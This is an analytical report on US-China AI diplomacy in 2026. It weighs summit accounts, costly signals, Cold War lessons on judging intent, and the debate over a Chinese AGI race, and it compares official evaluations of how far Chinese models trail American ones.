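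Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each government published its own account. Comparing them is useful because the two sides have different reasons to exaggerate, and neither can easily deny a commitment that both reported.

After the May meeting, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compared the two announcements in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that the governments meant different things by the term. Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Liu considers this ambiguity useful to both.

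The September accounts were more specific about AI. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese list. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet. The last row of the table comes from November.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
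|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet next in or by November | Yes | Yes |
| A communication channel for AI incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Both sides to call AI "super intelligence" | Yes | No; the list uses "AI" throughout |
| Humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI | Yes, in a television interview | No |

The dialogue and the channel are the safest items, because both governments committed to them in writing and set a date for the next meeting. Both also have a real interest in a channel that could stop an accident from escalating. But Berkowitz notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

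The claim in the third row is minor but unusually easy to check. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the White House had a reason to announce that China had adopted it. If China had, its official English texts should use the term. Xinhua's list, published within a day of the fact sheet, did not use it, and neither did Xinhua's account of the November meeting. Either Xi never agreed or China did not act on the agreement. If the White House overstated something this trivial, an analyst has a modest reason to look harder at its other claims.

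The military item matters much more. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the business channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the interview, and AsiaOne (2026) carried the story under the same headline, but both reports rely on Bessent's account alone. His account is more credible because he was on the trip. However, he had also worked on the incident channel before the September summit, so he had a stake in showing that the AI talks were making progress.

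Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the Shenzhen meeting and does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which is broader and commits nobody to anything. Xi had made much the same point at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In the November account, Xinhua wrote that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but on AI it wrote only that Xi "said" what they should do.

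China does publish such agreements when it wants to. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their accounts.

A rough calculation shows how the two accounts combine. An analyst might start with a 30 percent chance that Xi explicitly accepted a rule about military decisions. Bessent would report such a rule 90 percent of the time if Xi had accepted it, and perhaps 30 percent of the time if Xi had only spoken generally about human control, since a hopeful listener could mistake one for the other. His interview therefore triples the odds and raises the estimate to 56 percent. If China's short public account would omit a genuine agreement 40 percent of the time and would never mention one that did not exist, its silence lowers the estimate to 34 percent. The two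 accounts nearly cancel out, but an analyst who read only the American one would have thought the agreement more likely than not.

Even a genuine agreement would be hard to interpret. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person once approved the software. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen, so neither government gave up anything else to show it was serious.

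Each side also explains the other's motives, and these claims deserve less weight than claims about what happened in the meetings. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They had no evident access to the White House's reasoning. They could have offered this explanation, which flattered Chinese readers, whatever Washington's motives were.

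### Costly signals in AI

A government that wants to be believed could take a costly action instead of making a statement. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, sorts costly signals into four kinds by when the sender bears the cost. The examples below come from that paper, and the last column is this report's judgment of what an outsider could confirm without relying on the sender's word.

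| Kind of cost | Example in AI | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: breaking a public promise would be embarrassing | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models | The promise; seldom whether anyone keeps it |
| Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start | Registration of algorithms, large testing facilities | The public register and the buildings; not how strict the tests are |
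| Installment costs: the sender keeps paying over time | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centers | A great deal if inspectors can enter; otherwise buildings and power use |
| Reducible costs: the sender pays first but can recover the money later | More interpretable models, work on technical standards | Much about an open-weight model; little about a secret one |

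A promise constrains a government only if someone can punish it for breaking that promise. An American president who breaks a pledge may face opposition from Congress, the courts and the press. Chinese leaders face less open criticism, so the consequences of breaking the same pledge may be milder for them. Breaking it can still hurt them abroad, particularly with countries that have signed on to their proposals.

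Sunk costs are easier to see, but an expensive project does not always reveal good intentions. A country that wanted safe military AI would build a large testing center, but so would a country that wanted its weapons to hit their targets, so the center is almost no evidence of which aim a country has. China's internet regulator publishes lists of registered algorithms, so foreigners can confirm that registration happens, but they cannot see the companies' security assessments, which would show how demanding the process is.

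Accounting for chips is the most promising of these signals. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers in a data center with a manufacturer's sales records, and their repeated visits would burden a government planning to cheat much more than an honest one. They would still miss chips in an undeclared building. The scheme would also require each country to let a rival into some of its most valuable facilities, which neither the United States nor China has agreed to do.

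Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also treat Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude as a costly signal of restraint, because the company gave up a chance to be first on the market. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, which looks worse in the comparison, so she was not praising her own organization. The sacrifice was probably real, but outsiders learned of the delay largely from Anthropic and could not see how ready the model had been. A rival government would have the same difficulty checking any laboratory's claim to be holding something back.

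The military pledge that Bessent described would be harder still to verify. From a distance, a strike that an officer considered carefully looks the same as one that an officer approved without reading the screen, and a programmer could remove the approval step without moving any equipment. The incident channel is easier to check. Each government could place a test call at an unannounced hour and record how long the other took to answer. If both published their records, outsiders could compare them.

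## Judging what a government intends

A test call can show whether an incident channel works, but not whether the government at the other end wants to use it. Testimony about intent is usually weaker than testimony about capability, partly because so few people can give it. Thousands of Soviet engineers, soldiers and railway workers would have seen some part of a large missile force, while only a handful of men in Moscow knew what they hoped to do with one. Garthoff writes that American judgments of Soviet intentions in the late 1940s and early 1950s rested on no concrete intelligence, and that analysts who reasoned from communist ideology could reach opposite conclusions.

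A government's aims can also change faster than its equipment. Khrushchev may have meant it when he promised in January 1960 to cut his armed forces by a third, but eighteen months later he suspended the cut. Even a source who reported his intentions accurately in 1960 would have misled anyone still relying on that report after the suspension.

Governments also respond to each other. Garthoff criticizes American estimators for treating Soviet intentions as fixed, when they depended partly on what the United States did, including what it did because of the estimates. Something similar may be happening with AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a participant at a Shanghai meeting in 2025 complained about the US government's new AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant thought this made life harder for people in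 China arguing for safety rules.

### What the Air Force thought Moscow wanted

In December 1958 all the US intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union was seeking clear military superiority "if possible". By February 1960, when they issued the delayed estimates for 1959, most of them had changed their minds. They now thought that Soviet forces existed mainly to deter an attack, and that Soviet leaders would like a decisive advantage but were not counting on one by any particular date.

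The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He wrote in one footnote that Soviet forces were as likely to be meant for "outright military conquest as for any other purpose", and in another that Soviet rulers wanted, "at the earliest practicable date", enough superiority to force their will on the United States by threats or to destroy it as a world power with acceptable losses. In the estimate of December 1960, the Air Force dissented five more times. It warned of a "very critical twenty-four month period" in which Moscow might make the United States choose between war and backing down.

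A crisis did come within the 24 months, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. But its occurrence alone doesn't show the warning was right, because Garthoff attributes the crisis to Soviet weakness in long-range missiles, and Moscow backed down.

The later missile counts also contradict the Air Force's view. A government that wanted superiority as soon as practicable would hardly have deployed only four ICBMs while it waited for a better model, or stopped at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965 while the United States was building 1,000. Soviet leaders may still have wanted superiority, as most governments would, and by 1971 they had built a much larger force. Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, also has some interest in the main text looking better than the dissenting footnotes. But the dissents were about how urgently the Soviets sought superiority and how willing they were to fight, and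 the evidence is against the dissents on both points.

The dissents look partly like mirror-imaging. American Air Force commanders wanted clear superiority and assumed the Soviets wanted it too. They were much slower to assume that the Soviets might share their fear of a surprise attack. Garthoff notes that in Soviet estimates, as in American ones, the other side always started the war.

The Air Force's reasoning was also circular. It forecast a huge Soviet missile force largely because it believed Moscow wanted superiority, and the forecast then made that aim seem more plausible.

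### Preparing for the worst case

Many estimators outside the Air Force also leaned toward the worst plausible case. They thought that underestimating the Soviets could bring defeat, while overestimating them would only mean buying more defense than necessary. According to Garthoff, nobody directly asked whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one.

An official can have good reason to insure against something unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is racing to build a decisive weapon. Facing that race unprepared would mean losing 100 units of whatever the official cares about. A crash program would use up five units and reduce the loss from a race to 20. The expected loss is 10 without the program and seven with it, so the official should fund the program even while thinking that there is probably no race.

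The answer changes if the rival reacts. Suppose a rival that was not racing has an even chance of starting when it sees the program. The chance of a race is then 55 percent, and the expected loss with the program rises to 16. If an analyst reports the worst case as if it were the likely one, an official may believe the race has already begun and overlook the risk that the program will start it.

### What leaders and agencies pay attention to

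In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used government archives to study how people judge an adversary's intentions. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She compared indicators a careful observer might use, including the adversary's weapons, military doctrine and actions that involve a real sacrifice, such as withdrawing troops.

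She found that leaders and intelligence agencies tended to use different indicators. Leaders gave a lot of weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and to behavior that fitted what they already believed. Advisers in the same government could therefore disagree about whether a Soviet action meant anything. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on the adversary's military forces, which they had the staff and methods to count. Neither group used costly signals as consistently as theorists would expect.

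Personal impressions can be right or badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over a series of summits, and saw before his intelligence agencies did that Soviet aims were changing.

Three cases are too few to show how every government behaves, but the pattern fits the Air Force, which counted missiles and inferred aims from them. Judgments of China could go wrong in similar ways. An agency that is good at counting chips may treat a large stock of them as proof of a plan, and a president who has just had a friendly summit may mistake goodwill for a commitment.

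### The call for a Manhattan Project

One dispute about intent, over whether the Chinese government is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), has already affected American policy. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its top recommendation. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the Commission's annual report that year, calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its top priority rating.

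The chapter has plenty of evidence that China wants to be strong in AI. It cites the 2017 development plan and estimates that the state had put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, with perhaps another $47.5 billion to come. It describes a target of raising national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and counts about 50 companies developing AI models. It also has evidence that China was behind, including a remark by Alibaba's chairman that Chinese firms trailed their American peers by at least two years.

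None of this shows that Beijing had decided to build AGI. A government that wanted cheap AI in every factory would also pay for chips and data centers. The Commission could defend its recommendation without claiming that China is racing to build AGI, by arguing that the United States would gain from being first whatever China did. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, made roughly that argument to Axios (2025). But another, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

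The Commission exists to warn Congress about China, so it has more reason to report a race than to deny one. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. American laboratories have a similar interest. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If the report is right, Altman made this claim seven years before Helberg did, and nobody has yet shown that the project exists.

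### The critics

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to the Commission's report the day it came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also looked at China's 2017 plan, which set a target of one trillion yuan for the country's AI industry in 2030. That target is not far above a commercial forecast for China's AI market, and much too small for a country that expects machines to transform its economy.

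Lovely is right that Helberg's claim had no support in the report. Lovely's own evidence about China is weaker, because Chinese officials wrote the 2017 plan five years before ChatGPT and could have changed their aims since. He also lists technical mistakes in the report, such as a reference to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". These mistakes show that the Commission was careless about AI, but it could still be right about Beijing's intentions.

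A reader's comment that Lovely reprinted offers better evidence. It summarizes what Steve Hsu heard from investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Hsu, an American, had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. He reported seeing no interest in an AI arms race among the people he met, who expected China to let the Americans go first and then catch up cheaply. This account is secondhand, and his hosts may have wanted to reassure an American visitor. But Hsu was inclined to talk up China's ambitions, so his report counts for more than the same report from someone who opposed racing.

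In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made the fullest case that China isn't racing to build AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a major state project to build it. In their view, American companies were racing one another and using China as the justification. They also want the two countries to cooperate on AI risks, which is easier to recommend if China isn't racing. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as accepting that a lead in AI could at some point become permanent, which is the fear behind the race.

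The critics are less independent of one another than they appear. Much of the Transformer article is based on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also doubt that China is racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lovely and an earlier paper by two of the three, *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, appears in Lovely's article, in Transformer and in two of the later articles discussed below. He is well informed, but an analyst should treat these appearances as a single source.

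### What Chinese laboratories say they want

The strongest evidence for a race comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek puts AGI ahead of profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on a state-owned outlet's account of the leaked transcript. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its report, carried by Fortune (2026), attributed DeepSeek's pause in fundraising partly to Liang's frustration at seeing his comments online. The South China Morning Post had separately reported Liang's commitment to AGI, citing a source familiar with the funding round.

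Other companies use similar language. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He called himself an outlier. He also described the laboratories as "fast followers" that hope to build on American safety work, a strategy that would make little sense for a laboratory determined to finish first.

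Announcing such a goal helps a company attract researchers and investors who want to be part of something historic. Liang's claim is more believable because he has put his own money behind it. He was the largest investor in DeepSeek's funding round and has funded the laboratory with his hedge fund's wealth, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes. But this is evidence of Liang's aims, not the government's. People had expected a state chip fund to lead the round, and it did not.

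### What the government has said and paid for

AGI is a small part of Chinese policy in 2026. The Five-Year Plan released in March says that China will "explore development paths" for it. According to Transformer, the AI Plus opinions of 2025, which set dated targets for AI adoption, do not mention AGI. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for innovation, safety, respect for different cultures and global governance. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on the speech, presents AI as an engine of growth for every industry.

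In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning shows that people close to the leadership have considered very powerful AI, but it doesn't show what they would do about it. A government that expects an intelligence explosion might hurry to control the first one or try to prevent it. *Qiushi*'s *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a commentary posted on the journal's website later that month, favors keeping AI under human control and starting international cooperation with easy subjects such as disaster relief. Beijing would have reason to publish such a commentary whatever it was building, since it wants to look responsible abroad and discourage American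 restrictions.

The spending is also ambiguous. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state project on the Silicon Valley model would need. The Commission's chapter, however, describes a national network meant to pool data centers, and at least 16 local governments that had gathered scarce chips in state-run centers. But those governments were handing out coupons so that companies could use the chips cheaply, which spreads computing power across many users. A crash program would concentrate it on a few enormous training runs.

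### Four explanations and what would tell them apart

"Racing" can describe several situations. The table shows what an analyst might expect to see under each of four hypotheses. The second and third can both be true, because companies may pursue AGI under a government that cares more about adoption.

| Observable sign | State-led race | Company-led race | Priority on adoption | Concealed state race | Tells them apart? |
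|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories name AGI as their goal | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Hardly |
| Leaders stress adoption and human control | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely | Hardly |
| National plans give AGI a budget or a deadline | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | **Yes:** open state race |
| Private money pays for the largest training runs | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible, as cover | Partly |
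| Laboratories short of chips put training ahead of customers | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | **Yes:** race or adoption |
| The state gathers advanced chips for one or two projects | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | **Yes:** any state race |
| Leading researchers stop publishing and leave their companies together | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | **Yes:** concealment |
| Large data centers draw power that no known user explains | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | **Yes:** concealment |

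Most of the public argument has been about the first two rows, which are the least useful. The evidence for the fifth row is mixed. Lin Junyang said serving customers used most of his team's computing power at Alibaba, while Liang says DeepSeek puts research first.

Kuiken has argued for the last hypothesis. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him in May 2025 as saying, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and that Americans should assume so "at all times". Someone who always assumes this learns nothing from what Chinese laboratories release.

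Public documents cannot refute an observer who says a state is racing to build AGI, because the race could be concealed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance of an open state race, a 10 percent chance of a concealed one, and a 70 percent chance of no race. The analyst also assumes that a government racing openly would mention AGI as cautiously as the Five-Year Plan does 10 percent of the time, while a government racing in secret or not racing would do so 60 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the cautious wording would appear in 20 with an open race, 60 with a concealed race and 420 with no race. Seeing that wording therefore lowers the chance of an open race to 4 percent but slightly raises the chance of a concealed one, to 12 percent.

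The last three rows describe how to test for concealment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an intelligence agency could track the power that Chinese data centers use, the flow of smuggled chips and the most important researchers. If such a search had a 60 percent chance of exposing a secret project and found nothing, the agency could lower the 12 percent estimate to about 5 percent, but outsiders who had not searched could not.

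### What the evidence supports in late 2026

The evidence best fits a government that puts adoption first and several companies trying to build AGI, mostly by following the Americans closely. It gives little support to Helberg's claim if "China" means the state. It does not rule out a secret program, but the chip shortage makes one harder to run, because officials would have to take computing power from laboratories that already complain they have too little.

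The critics' position has also weakened since 2024. In September 2026 Thompson, after interviewing a dozen experts, wrote that the old certainty about China's lack of interest in AGI was fading. The Five-Year Plan now mentions AGI, and laboratory leaders publicly discuss self-improving AI. Sheehan doubts that Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a path to AGI, but he calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". "China is not racing" reasonably summarized government policy when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote it, but it is too simple a description of DeepSeek.

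Analysts should revisit any judgment of the Chinese government's intentions often, because the government could start a race without first building an industry. It already funds chips, builds data centers and has close ties to the laboratories. If it ordered Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot to pool their best chips for a single model, an analyst should abandon the adoption hypothesis that day, whatever the project was called in the next Five-Year Plan.

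## Checking testimony against measurements: how far behind are Chinese models?

In 2026, well-informed people have estimated that China is anywhere from two to eight months behind the United States in AI. Unlike claims about a government's intentions, these estimates can be checked against measurements, because anyone can download and test Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's best model. Such measurements can explain much of the spread in the estimates and rule out part of it.

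### Turning a claim into a test

The claim "China is about six months behind" is too vague to test. An analyst could make it testable by specifying the dates, models and tasks: "On December 3, 2026, the best public Chinese model performs about as well, on tasks its developer has not seen, as the best public American model did on June 3." Before looking at any scores, the analyst can then write down which results would count against the claim. It overstates the gap if the Chinese model matches American models from September, and understates it if the Chinese model matches only those from February.

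Tests of the models themselves come closest to showing how far behind Chinese models are. Evaluators can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so the developer cannot see the questions or substitute a better model. To test a closed model, they have to send the questions to a service that the developer or its partners run.

Researchers estimate a country's computing power by adding up chip imports, domestic production and company sales. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That would give China about a seventh of the American total. Jake Sullivan's figure of 40 percent is much higher, but he compared China with Nvidia's output and included chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

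Data centers are hard to hide, and satellite pictures of their cooling equipment and substations allow a rough estimate of how much power they can draw. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts for restricted Nvidia chips in China would mean about a million chips if each took 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, or 1.5 million if each took one kilowatt. Satellite pictures cannot show which chips are inside a building or whether they are switched on.

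Finally, outsiders can estimate what a model cost to train if its developer has published the design. They did this with DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model with a technical report that put the training cost at $5.576 million. Most people in the industry assumed that a model this good would cost many times as much. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as investors asked whether AI companies needed so many chips.

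DeepSeek got its $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips, which DeepSeek owned. Many news stories treated it as the full cost of building a rival to ChatGPT, though DeepSeek had never claimed it was.

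The narrower claim survives a check against the published design. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token it processes, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this main stage, which means each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about 35 percent of the top speed of the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used, for 16-bit arithmetic, and 17 percent for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly relied on, neither of which is suspiciously high. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth as many chip-hours, its chips would have had to run faster than their maximum speed. A lie that large would have failed this check, though a subtler one might have passed.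 Outsiders can count the parameters in the downloaded file, but they must rely on DeepSeek's own report for the number of tokens.

American observers meanwhile argued about how many chips DeepSeek had. That January, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which sold training data to American laboratories, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred from China. Two months earlier, SemiAnalysis's founder had posted that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H100 and weaker models designed to comply with the US rules. Wang did not name his source, but the matching number suggests that the two claims had a common origin and that "Hopper" became "H100" in the retelling. SemiAnalysis then published a breakdown and pointed out that 50,000 Hoppers were not the same as 50,000 H100s.

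Its breakdown was roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but an H20 is about 15 percent as fast. Together, the chips would have had the raw speed of about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's version implied. Liang Wenfeng's leaked figure of about 20,000 H-series chips is close to that, but the match could be a coincidence, because he was speaking in 2026 and DeepSeek could have bought or retired chips by then.

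SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the training figure. Both numbers could be right. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips for less than two months, and a company with 50,000 chips could do that with 4 percent of them. Much of the public argument compared the cost of one training run with the price of a whole company's equipment. The actual disagreement was about the H100s. Nvidia later said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, but Nvidia's record on smuggling makes its statement weak evidence.

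### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. In an evaluation published on May 1, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI ran V4 on nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, choosing the values that best explain who solved what. On the scale CAISI uses:

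*odds that a model solves a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)*

V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. To turn the score into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 most resembled, which was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months before V4.

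DeepSeek's own results were very different. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

The detailed scores help explain how both results could come from honest testing. On six of CAISI's nine tests, V4 was an average of only four percentage points behind GPT-5.5. These included all three mathematics tests, where both models got nearly everything right. On the other three, it was about 35 points behind:

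| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a software tool in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The questions in PortBench and in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set are not public. A model can do well on public questions because its developer trained it on them or on very similar ones, so a drop on unseen questions is a warning sign. But memorized answers cannot fully explain V4's results, because it did worst on the hacking challenges, which are public. V4 may have been weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

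### Objections to the private tests and the cost comparison

CAISI has a stake in how its results look. When it evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". An evaluator whose boss makes such claims needs to show its work, but outsiders can't inspect the questions in PortBench.

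The secrecy also affects the two sides unequally. CAISI ran V4 on servers under its own control, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. But CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes sending questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Those services received the questions, even if nobody kept them. There is no sign that an American company trained on them, but a Chinese critic could fairly ask how CAISI would know if one had.

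CAISI has partial answers to the charge of bias. It committed to its set of tests before it had the results, so it could not drop the ones that V4 did well on. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to make sure it had set the model up properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which an evaluator trying to make Chinese models look bad would probably not have done, since the mathematics scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

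Tests chosen in advance can still be the wrong tests. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, so the puzzles in the one abstract reasoning test, out of nine tests overall, counted for as much as all three mathematics tests together. A reader who cares about office work might reasonably give the puzzles less weight, and V4 would then look closer to the American models.

The cost comparison depends even more on which American model is chosen. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. But when it evaluated DeepSeek's V4, it found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI had picked GPT-5.4 mini by ruling out American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token. That rule is sensible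 for a customer looking for a bargain, but it excludes most of the American models that would make DeepSeek look cheap.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an earlier model of similar hacking ability. The average cost of a task that both could reliably solve was $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for V4, a ratio of about 45. Both evaluators may have calculated correctly. Their answers also depend on advertised prices, which a company can set below its own computing costs.

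CAISI's finding that V4 was usually cheaper deserves more trust than the 2025 result because, unlike that result, it did not help the case for American dominance.

### Official tests of later Chinese models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and claimed that it was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was level with Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of four months.

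The estimated gap fell from eight months in May to six in July, but part of that improvement may have come from a change in the tests. The GLM-5.2 assessment did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 had trailed badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about 42 percent, no better than V4, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent.

UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on its own hacking tasks. On a longer exercise that requires breaking into a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and it thinks it may have slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it did not tune its setup to them. The two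 institutes are not fully independent because they work together, but they used different questions and both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6.

The July launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a headline can claim much more than tests support. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its title largely on the model's first place in an Arena ranking for designing web pages. A week later, the American and British institutes tried K3 on the simulated network. NIST reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes had less time and access than usual, and estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single test.

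Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, quotes CAISI's September finding that GLM-5.3 was the "most cyber-capable" open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That shows fast progress, but it doesn't measure the gap with American models, because both models compared are Chinese. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry measured that gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

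Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released its weights on November 4. The best official test so far is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on our* (2026), from December 8. The model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. UK AISI concluded that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held" since July.

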